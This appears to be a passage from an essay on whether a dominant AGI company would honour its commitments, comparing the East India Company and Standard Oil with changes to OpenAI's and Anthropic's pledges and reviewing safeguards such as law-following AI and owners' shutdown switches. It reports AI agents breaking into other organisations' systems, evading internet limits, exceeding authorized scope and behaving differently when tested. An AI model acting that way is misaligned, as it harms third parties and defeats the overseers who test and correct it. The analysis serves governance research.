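The change of government did not restore the payments the Company had promised. The emperor's tribute did not resume, and the nawab's allowance stayed at the level to which the Company had cut it in 1772. If a government took over an AI firm, as Forethought expects it might, the firm's foreign creditors could be in the same position.

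### Which of these conditions would an AGI firm lack?

Parliament had its best opportunity to regulate the Company when the Company needed a loan. Like the English king after 1688, the Company accepted limits on its power in exchange for money. A dominant firm would not need the money, so a state that waited for a financial crisis before regulating it might never get the chance.

The Company also needed **a charter that expired**. From 1793 Parliament renewed it for 20 years at a time, so ministers could impose new conditions without having to justify taking away a permanent right. Modern companies usually exist indefinitely, though a state could issue them licences that expire. The Company's charter was valuable because the state kept other British merchants out of its trade, until Parliament opened trade with India to them in 1813. But an AGI firm's advantage would come from technology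 its rivals lacked, and it would keep that advantage after a licence expired.

**People and property within reach of the state** made the Company easier to control. Its directors met in London, and it turned Bengal's taxes into profit by buying textiles and tea and shipping them to warehouses in the city, within reach of customs officers. A dominant AGI company might be in a similar position, because its owners would have to live in some country and its first data centres would probably be in its home country. Of the conditions that made the Company easier to control, this one seems the most likely to persist, at least until the AGI company could defend those data centres or operate without them.

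Shareholders who live near a parliament can also influence it. Many prominent people owned Company shares. Edmund Burke's family had speculated in them, and when the price fell in 1769, his new country estate was at risk. For the next few years he defended the Company's privileges against Parliament, long before he led the prosecution of Hastings. Legislators whose savings depended on a dominant firm might feel the same conflict, even if they had never met anyone who worked there.

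The British state also had **stronger forces**, including the Royal Navy, so the Company couldn't have fought Britain even though it could defeat Indian rulers. Admiral Charles Watson commanded the British ships that helped to recapture Calcutta in 1757 and was one of the commanders who promised the nawab peace. The Company remained vulnerable at sea. In May 1769 news reached London that a French fleet had entered the Indian Ocean and that the ruler of Mysore had invaded the Company's territory, and the Company's share price fell 16% in a month. A dominant firm might escape the check of a stronger state if it turned its wealth into military force.

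Finally, the British state **had time**. Parliament passed the Regulating Act in 1773, eight years after the Company began collecting Bengal's taxes, and the Company's finances weakened in those years. A firm whose capital doubled every year would grow 256-fold over the same period. The 1773 law was poor, but Parliament was able to discover its faults and try again in 1784, whereas a state facing a dominant firm might get only one attempt.

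### Was the Company typical?

The English East India Company was an extreme example of a common type, the "company-state", a trading firm run for profit whose charter let it make war, make peace and govern. The historian Philip Stern coined the term in his work on the Company, according to a 2022 book review in *World History Connected*. Phillips and Sharman (2020) argue in *Outsourcing Empire* that company-states, more than sovereign states, drove European expansion, and they find examples in North America as well as Asia. The Dutch East India Company had similar powers and also ended under the control of its home state, which nationalized it in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799.

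These companies are good evidence that a business can govern people and treat them as a source of profit. They are weaker evidence that a state can regain control of any powerful company, because European states had given the company-states their sovereign powers and could lawfully take those powers back. A dominant firm might acquire similar powers without any official granting them, because the police, the courts and the tax office had come to depend on its AI.

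### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, by contrast, dominated an industry without governing anyone. Around 1880 it refined about 90% of American oil. It had no army, and the United States could have sent police or soldiers to any of its refineries.

Standard Oil evaded the law for decades before it obeyed. State laws made it hard for a company in one state to own companies in others, so in 1882 its owners transferred the shares of about 40 companies to nine trustees, who ran them as a single business. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave this trust. The trustees announced they would dissolve the trust, took years to do so, and in 1899 regrouped the businesses under Standard Oil of New Jersey. New Jersey had changed its law to let one company own others, so the owners kept control of almost everything the Ohio court had tried to separate.

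The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906 under the Sherman Antitrust Act, a national law that the company could not escape by moving to another state. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the company and gave it six months to comply. Standard Oil did so, splitting into 34 separate companies.

The order cost Standard Oil's owners little, because they received shares in all the new companies in proportion to what they had owned before. Rockefeller, who had held about a quarter of Standard Oil, now held about a quarter of each part. Investors soon valued the parts more highly than the whole, and he became richer than ever. The company's share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds by the time of the break-up in 1911, because new oil fields had helped its rivals grow.

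Standard Oil obeyed its breakup order when a court could have forced it to, which fits the argument that a company might stop obeying the law once no one can enforce it. But its owners also had little to gain by refusing, because they kept their wealth. If a court broke up an AGI firm in the same way, the same few people might still control every part. To reduce their power, the court would have to take away some of that control, which they might be much less willing to lose.

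### Weaker and stronger opponents

Both companies evaded rules whether or not the authorities were strong enough to enforce them. The East India Company's employees misused trading passes in Bengal and ignored bans from London, while Standard Oil moved from one legal form to another under courts that worked well. Evasion alone is therefore weak evidence that a company has escaped the law.

Renegotiations are more revealing because their results depended on which side was stronger. Each new treaty with a nawab left him with less money, while each major bargain with Parliament after 1767 left the Company less independent, even when it received a loan or a guaranteed dividend in return. If an AI company's agreements with its government steadily changed in the company's favour, that could be an early sign that power was shifting to the company, long before it disobeyed an order.

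Open defiance worked best against people who could not retaliate. The Company stopped paying tribute to the emperor and faced almost no consequences, although it had lost a war when it challenged a much stronger emperor in the 1680s. In Calcutta, however, the council defied a British court while Britain was far stronger than the Company, because the court was months away from help and ministers in London did not want to lose Bengal's revenue. A state can be strong enough to enforce the law and still choose not to because it would lose too much by doing so, as in Thompson's model of sanctions.

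The comparison between Bengal and Britain has other weaknesses. The Company's leaders were British and had sworn loyalty to their own government. Many of them thought they owed more to Parliament than to an Indian ruler whose government they had conquered, regardless of the power either had over them. Prejudice and distance probably affected their conduct along with the difference in force, and we can't tell from the record how much each mattered.

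Two selected companies could not settle the question even without these difficulties. Both are famous partly because they behaved badly and partly because a state eventually stopped them. A company that kept its promises while it was powerful would have caused fewer scandals and received less attention from historians. One that permanently escaped its state's control might now be considered a country. Both companies also answered to governments with established courts and legislatures, so they provide little evidence of what would have happened under a weaker home state.

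The more fundamental objection is that every ruler in history has had rivals and needed people. The East India Company fought the French, the Marathas and Mysore, and it depended on Indian soldiers, weavers and taxpayers. Herd could reasonably attribute much of the Company's cruelty to greed and fear, which he expects a secure owner of superintelligence to lose. But the Company's needs also restrained it. It had to borrow from Parliament, and it lost India after its soldiers rebelled. A company that needed nobody would have no reason to tax starving farmers, but it also wouldn't depend on their survival.

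## AI companies' record on their own promises and legal duties

The companies trying to build AGI have made written promises about what they would do if they succeeded, and they have already changed several. Their record is more direct evidence than the history of the trading companies, because some of the people running them might one day run a dominant firm. But no company has yet built AGI or made enough profit for its main promises to be expensive to keep.

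### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing, more than it could raise in donations, so it created a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors would receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would belong to the nonprofit, whose board would also control the company. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff, in which case most of the wealth from AGI would have gone to the nonprofit. By comparison, a Windfall Clause with the illustrative rates never takes more than half of a firm's profits.

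OpenAI's investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Congress in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped their profits. But OpenAI had also said in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

OpenAI also negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples. By 2021 Altman was describing it as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. In 2023 The Economist reported a change that would raise the first investors' cap by 20% a year from 2025. Ten such increases would raise a cap of 100 times the investment to 619 times.

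Some early OpenAI investors may have been close to their limit of 100 times their investment by 2025. An investor who bought in when the company was worth $3 billion would have reached that limit at a valuation of $300 billion, if later share sales did not dilute the stake. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter about the company's plans. The letter also quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said that some newer investors could withhold money, or demand it back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure.

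In May 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it would remove the cap, saying it "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. This is reasonable for a competitive market, where no single company is likely to make an enormous profit, but it also supports keeping a cap that would apply if one company did become dominant. OpenAI did not keep one. The company was still losing money, so it gave up the promise before it owed the nonprofit anything under the cap.

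### How two attorneys general bargained for the public

OpenAI had proposed a larger change in December 2024. It wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would have held shares in it but lost control of it, and would have run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

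Outsiders usually can't stop a company from changing its own structure, but they had a way to stop OpenAI because it was legally a charity. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case were all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started a review in October 2024 and was working with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

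The Not For Private Gain letter, dated 17 April 2025, urged Jennings and Bonta to stop the plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because money could no longer buy it the same influence over how AGI was developed. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

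On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. A week later, Not For Private Gain replied that this might mean little, because directors chosen by the nonprofit would have the same duty to weigh profit against the mission as directors chosen by investors. The nonprofit could dismiss them for favouring profit, but their replacements would have the same duty and might reach the same decision. Only significant shareholders could sue to enforce the company's public purpose. The campaigners knew of no reported case of shareholders in any Delaware public benefit corporation doing so, although the law creating such corporations was more than ten years old.

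In October 2025, Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring after obtaining 20 commitments from OpenAI. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes the most important ones. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Bonta set out his terms in a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025) and told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

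Both offices kept some power to check on the company afterwards. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), senior executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and pay for the experts they hire to examine it.

The nonprofit's control is still weaker than it was. On matters other than safety and security, such as lobbying legislatures, the company's directors may weigh profit against the mission. Only the nonprofit can appoint these directors, but two-thirds of the shareholders can remove up to a third of them in any 12 months. All of the company's first directors also sat on the nonprofit's board, which had only one other member, so almost all of the nonprofit's directors were supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year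 at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to assert itself at least once, by dismissing Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days with a largely new board. Employees can restrain a company's leader, as the Manhattan Project's size suggested, but here they protected him from the board that had the legal right to remove him.

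### Shares instead of a surplus

The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap in exchange for 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

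Whether this exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps on all investors' and employees' returns totaled $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the old arrangement, while a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the caps, but the stake would bring only $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. The nonprofit does better with the stake until total payments reach about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that.

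The public therefore gained if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but probably lost if it comes to dominate the economy. The nonprofit's stake can also shrink if OpenAI sells new shares. The warrant rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, and Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could influence the safety committee when it decides whether to delay a model.

This was a renegotiation, because OpenAI changed its promise openly and with the regulators' agreement. The regulators, Jennings and Bonta, considerably improved the terms for the nonprofit. In January 2025 the press had reported that it might receive a stake worth about $30 billion, or roughly 9% to 19% of the company, but no control.

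### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves by abandoning its charitable purpose. He asked the court to remove both men, undo the 2025 restructuring, and award damages that press reports put at between $134 billion and $150 billion.

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late and, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explains, did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI had argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure, provided he controlled it.

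Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said he first understood in 2023 how far OpenAI had changed. OpenAI answered that someone so close to the company in its early years should have known long before.

Time limits on lawsuits can therefore help whichever side wants to leave things as they are. They would protect a Windfall Clause from shareholders who objected years after the signing, but in Oakland they protected a company accused of abandoning its purpose. If a firm moves away from a promise in many small steps, it may be unclear when the breach happened until it is too late to sue over any step. A distributor would be wise to object to the first step, even if little money was at stake.

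Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI already has an appeal there against OpenAI, but International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes that as a separate case about trade secrets. A court may never decide whether OpenAI broke its promise to remain a charity. Because xAI competes with OpenAI, Musk's lawsuit is also weak evidence of whether someone without a rival's motives and money would have fought for so long.

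### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained another protection for the public. The 2019 deal made Microsoft the preferred partner for selling any technology "short of A.G.I.", Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI later stated that Microsoft's licences would exclude AGI, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had built it. VentureBeat noted that it was odd for six people to decide this, since researchers do not agree on what AGI is. According to The Decoder, the exclusion was meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use. Altman told Congress that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

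The clause let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's lawyers evidently wanted a more definite test. Willison quotes a report that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, the clause would not have started to protect the public until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

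When it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would now include models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, but Microsoft could have kept using the AGI.

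In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it were unchanged. Two months later they changed the deal again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run to 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison and others took that wording to mean that the AGI clause had ended.

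Both companies had good commercial reasons to remove it. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On annualized revenue of $50 billion, that is $10 billion a year. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have saved this money by showing that it had built AGI, and Microsoft could have gained as much by disputing that claim. The April terms gave Microsoft payments it could count on, capped the total OpenAI would pay, and let OpenAI sell through other cloud providers.

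Here too, the companies renegotiated the contract without breaking it, but the people the clause was supposed to protect had no say. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the original terms would have let OpenAI decide not to commercialize AGI if that had seemed best for humanity. OpenAI's nonprofit can still block a dangerous release, but it has no general right to govern AGI. A contract meant to benefit the public is safer if a representative of the public has to sign every change, as the distributor would under a Windfall Clause.

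### The pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI worried that companies close to AGI might race one another and neglect safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed in the next two years, according to the Charter text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

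OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to building AGI. It could therefore keep competing without breaking its commitment by concluding that no rival qualified. In their April 2025 letter, the campaigners wanted the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI had already reached that conclusion about the other leading companies.

That answer may soon matter, because Altman has said that somebody will probably develop AGI during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, from January 2027 the chance that some company will succeed within two years is better than even. But the Charter's pledge concerns a particular project, and any one rival might not have such a chance.

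Jennings and Bonta required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. An attorney in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions". But the Charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that the pledge would have to be in the certificate to be legally binding.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of its principles, in which Altman (2026) warned that power might end up in a few hands in the future. Euronews (2026) reported that the document leaves out the pledge to step aside for a rival. Willison noted the next day that the Charter had not changed since at least 2019, so the pledge is still in the Charter, which OpenAI has told two states it will follow. OpenAI has neither kept nor broken the pledge, because it has never acknowledged a rival that meets the conditions.

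The letter Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of breaking a simpler safety promise, to give 20% of its computing power to the team responsible for making AGI safe. No regulator or contract partner could demand that OpenAI provide the computing power. The letter's signatories opposed OpenAI's plans, but many of them had worked there.

### Pledges to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause developing its AI if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy containing that promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument is that a company that stops alone may only let its rivals overtake it.

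Anthropic's original pledge was meant for a time when stopping would hurt the company, most obviously because of fierce competition. The company changed the policy before that time came. This was a renegotiation only in a weak sense, because there was no other party whose agreement it needed.

Anthropic's revised policy, which makes an exception for close competition, gives the company less reason to pause today than the old one did. The exception would no longer apply if Anthropic became dominant, because a dominant firm has a significant lead by definition, but Anthropic could then change the policy again.

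AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, to their own disadvantage. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. Later that month Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

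These decisions count against the idea that AI companies never give up an advantage, because a new model is OpenAI's main product and its competitors were releasing theirs. The pauses are weaker evidence that the companies keep promises, since they were reacting to specific accidents and had not promised these pauses in advance. OpenAI could also afford to pause, as its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter. A company whose AI has just attacked another business has reason to fear lawsuits and lost customers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry, and a senator opened an inquiry into the break-in. The companies may have acted from conscience or from fear of the consequences, and only conscience would still restrain a dominant firm.

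### Legal duties and voluntary ones

Outsiders can enforce a safety rule only if they learn that a company has broken it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The break-ins were unintended, and the delay alone does not show that either company hid what it knew. But OpenAI and Anthropic held the records that explained what had happened, so investigators depended heavily on the companies they were investigating. Regulators would depend even more on a company that dominated the economy.

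On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord is too recent for the companies to have a record of keeping or breaking it.

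OpenAI's commitments to Delaware and California are much closer to a legal duty. When Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced them, she said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". State officials have authority over OpenAI because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015. Most of its competitors are not controlled by a charity, so no attorney general could have bargained with them on the same basis.

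### What the record implies for a dominant firm

If the companies' own explanations are true, a dominant firm might keep its promises better than they have. OpenAI said it gave up its profit cap because it needed investors and expected many companies to build AGI. Anthropic said it weakened its pledge because of competitors. A firm that funded itself and had no serious rival could not give these reasons. Herd, who blames competition for much of the harm that powerful people do, could fairly argue that these companies have never had the security he describes.

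A firm that reached dominance would be bound only by the obligations it still had by then. OpenAI no longer has its profit cap, which was designed for the case where it becomes the single dominant company. Competition and the need for money may be temporary, but promises given up because of them can be gone for good. This fits the commitment problem, except that the companies weakened their promises while they still needed other people's money, well before any of them was strong enough to refuse to keep them.

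Courts and regulators would also be missing, and they have fairly clearly influenced OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Ten months later, after long negotiations with two officials who could sue, it left much of that control in place, gave the nonprofit a larger stake and readopted the Charter. Ordinary bargaining may explain part of the change, and OpenAI was also under pressure from public criticism and Musk's lawsuit. Still, promises that an official could enforce were generally kept more fully than Anthropic's pledge to pause or OpenAI's promise of computing power.

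This comparison rests on a few promises that became famous, often because a company changed them. Companies also pay their suppliers, staff and taxes every day without anybody writing about it. The lack of open defiance in the record is weak evidence of how willing these companies are to obey the law. Courts could seize their money, so we would expect them to obey final orders whether or not they wanted to.

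The evidence is strongest for the years before a company dominates the economy. Companies whose leaders said they were building AGI for everyone's benefit have renegotiated their most expensive promises before they had to keep them, usually by lawful and public means. Their conduct so far cannot show how they would treat the remaining promises once nobody could hold them to account.

| Promise | What happened | Who had to agree | Result so far |
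|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | Removed in 2025 for a 26% stake and a warrant | OpenAI and its investors, with two attorneys general able to object | Renegotiation |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI (2019) | Narrowed in 2025 to appointing directors and overseeing safety | The same parties | Renegotiation |
| No AGI for Microsoft (2019) | Microsoft gained rights to AGI in 2025, and the rest of the clause ended in 2026 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Renegotiation |
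| OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival (2018) | Still in the Charter, missing from the 2026 principles | Nobody outside OpenAI decides when it applies | Untested, with room for evasion |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing for safety | Not delivered, according to Not For Private Gain | Nobody | Broken, if the accusation is right |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Made to depend on its lead over competitors in 2026 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Renegotiation without a counterparty |
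| General commitments to safety | Pauses and a shelved release in 2026 | Nobody, though investigators were watching | Keeping, at some cost |
| OpenAI's commitments to two states (2025) | In force, with regular meetings | Both attorneys general receive notice of major changes | Too early to judge |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies signed | No court can enforce it | Too early to judge |

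## Design proposals: keeping a firm bound when courts cannot

A chief executive who wants to break a contract needs help, such as an accountant to withhold the payment and a lawyer to justify it. At a dominant firm, AI would do most of this work, so several proposals try to bind the firm through its AI systems or whoever controls them. These measures all have to be in place while the firm still needs other people's money, chips or permission, and they are useful only if they still work when the firm wants to get rid of them.

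### AI that refuses illegal orders

Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, later helped develop one of these proposals. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law. It defines agents as AI systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. The law would give these agents duties but no rights, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls the proposal's central innovation.

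The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its owner. A competent henchman avoids crimes that the police would probably discover, because a fine would hurt its owner. It therefore avoids those crimes only while courts can punish them, as a dominant firm would according to the argument from lost enforcement. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order whether or not the courts worked, as some human employees do now.

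O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring such agents in government, where legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. They are less sure about private companies, because making developers prove that their AI is safe before releasing it could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. But their reason for starting with governments also applies to a dominant firm, since lawsuits would be a weak deterrent there too.

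The proposal for law-following agents leaves open which laws they should follow. Its examples of the most important ones include the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, but not contract law. Breaking a contract is not usually a crime, so an agent that followed only those laws might help a firm withhold a windfall payment. It might stop helping once a court had ordered the firm to pay, since defying a court can be a crime.

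A firm can also break a promise to pay by doing nothing, in which case its AI has no illegal order to refuse. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a broader aim, in which AI also carries out the actions the law requires. An AI that managed the firm's money would then send the payment when it was due and refuse an order to cancel it.

### Who decides what the law means?

An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a conclusion that no court would accept, then act on it throughout the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents instead predict how a court would rule. But if a firm could frighten every judge in the country, an agent that took this into account would correctly predict that the firm would win, and would conclude that its plans were legal. The agent should therefore predict what an honest court would decide. American federal judges face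 a similar task when they must predict how a state's highest court would apply that state's law, and they can't base the prediction on a rumour that one of its judges takes bribes.

This would give judges a lot of power. If a single district judge could change how every agent read the law, a firm would only need to win over that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over how agents should read the law first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

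Law-following AI would do much less to prevent evasion. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial information and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people would never notice. An AI that followed the spirit of the law might decline to use them, but Kolt thinks it is an open question whether researchers can build one.

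It would not prevent renegotiation either. If the firm persuaded a legislature to cancel its debt, its agents would follow the new law. The firm might not even need lobbyists if lawmakers and judges used its AI. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some American judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt points out that agents drafting laws and agents deciding cases could run on the same company's model. The way that company trained the model would then influence both how laws were written and how courts interpreted them.

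### Retraining the AI

An owner who found these refusals inconvenient could try to train them out, or train a new model that never had them. O'Keefe and colleagues list several legal duties that would make this harder. For example, a state could make it illegal to develop an AI agent that does not follow the law, or to knowingly possess one. An order to retrain the firm's agents to stop following the law would then be illegal, and the agents should refuse to help. The owner would need human engineers willing to commit a crime, or an unrestricted model that somebody had kept. The owner could also get the law repealed first, and then the agents would have no reason to refuse.

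The state could also build a restriction into the hardware. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest AI chips that run only agents certified as law-following, much as an iPhone runs only apps that Apple permits. This could work well while the firm buys its chips from another company, but once it makes its own, it can leave the restriction out.

Outsiders would also need to know that the agents refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that nobody should entrust agents with government power without proof that they will obey the law even when told to break it. A tester could order an agent to forge a company's accounts and see what it did. But Kolt warns that AI agents often recognize a test and behave differently during it, and that a superhuman agent might break the law in ways no human tester could detect. AI could help to test other AI, though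 the result would be weak evidence if the same firm had built both. Even a perfect test would cover only the copy that the tester examined, and the firm could run its factories with a different model unless somebody could check what its data centres were running.

AI companies have not gone this far. According to Kolt, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models does not list obeying the law among its "hard constraints". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a rule could in principle require every AI's constitution to start with a section that overrides the rest, and Kolt suggests that this section could be the law. Research is also at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to present a consensus.

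### A switch for the factory's owner

Law-following AI leaves the firm in control of its machines but limits what they will do. Another approach would give the public some of that control. Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing the wealth from AGI by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that produce the wealth.

A basic income gives people money, but they can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also owns shares and can vote them. If citizens own the shares themselves, they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state, even if the company moves abroad. The proposed switch would give citizens the most control, because each could shut down, direct or destroy the equipment she owns.

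Suppose Ana owns a small automated factory. A dominant firm runs it, makes $1 million a year from it and pays her $100,000 in rent. One year the firm stops paying. If Ana has only legal title, she can sue and win, but the firm still controls the machines and nobody can make it pay her. If she has a working switch, she can shut the factory down, and the firm loses the income from it until it pays her or builds a replacement.

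How much this helps her depends on how easily the firm can replace the factory.

| | Slow replacement | Fast replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new factory | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Time to build it | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Income lost while building | $500,000 | about $38,000 |
| Total cost of losing Ana's factory | $2.5 million | about $88,000 |
| Value today of paying her rent forever, discounted at 10% a year | $1 million | $1 million |

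The firm does better to pay Ana if replacement is slow, but if it is fast, the firm can escape the rent for less than it owes her in a year. Better robots would therefore weaken her position, just as automation weakens a worker's threat to strike.

The switches would protect people for longer if all new equipment had them too. If the firm doubled its equipment every year and stopped fitting switches, the existing switches would cover half of its equipment after one year and an eighth after three.

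An owner of the firm who planned ahead might buy the switches. One switch among millions gives its holder little protection, so she might sell it cheaply, although the sale would also reduce her neighbours' protection. Trammell and Ho note that a scheme could restrict people's right to sell what they receive. The firm could also threaten people, or secretly rewire the machines so that the switches did nothing. Holders might not find out until they tried to use their switches, so they would need to test them regularly.

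Some threats would also be hard to believe. If Ana's factory made insulin, she might not want to shut it down over unpaid rent, and the firm could guess this. Trammell and Ho use the switch mainly to show what real control over capital would involve.

### Opening the firm to the world's investors

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the AGI company, including governments that are rivals of its home country. The home government would regulate the company but promise not to seize it. Bostrom prefers this to inventing a new institution, because company law and property rights are familiar and many powerful people already want to protect them. He thinks today's arrangement is already roughly like this, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

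Investors would receive part of the profits and could vote on how the company was run, but their share of the votes could differ from their share of the profits. In Bostrom's illustration, shares in one class carry one vote each, shares in another carry 10, and shares in a third carry 1,000. Suppose a company issued 900 million shares of the weakest class and one million of the strongest. Holders of the strongest class would get about 0.1% of the profits and 53% of the votes. If the founders held those shares, they could outvote investors around the world who owned almost the whole company. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely.

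Even a majority of the votes may not be enough, because shareholders also rely on enforcement. If the company's AI obeyed the chief executive personally, he could stop paying dividends or ignore a vote to dismiss him. Shares issued to a distributor under a Windfall Clause would have the same weakness. Law-following AI could help, since it would obey the lawful board and refuse orders from an executive the board had dismissed. Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that people will find it easier to see what should replace it once that period ends.

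Many of his safeguards protect the company from the state. He suggests putting data centres in several countries, holding some of the company's technology overseas and signing treaties against nationalization. The government could still block dangerous products and stop the development of more advanced models. But measures that reassure investors by ruling out a government takeover would also make it harder to regain control of a company that had stopped obeying the law.

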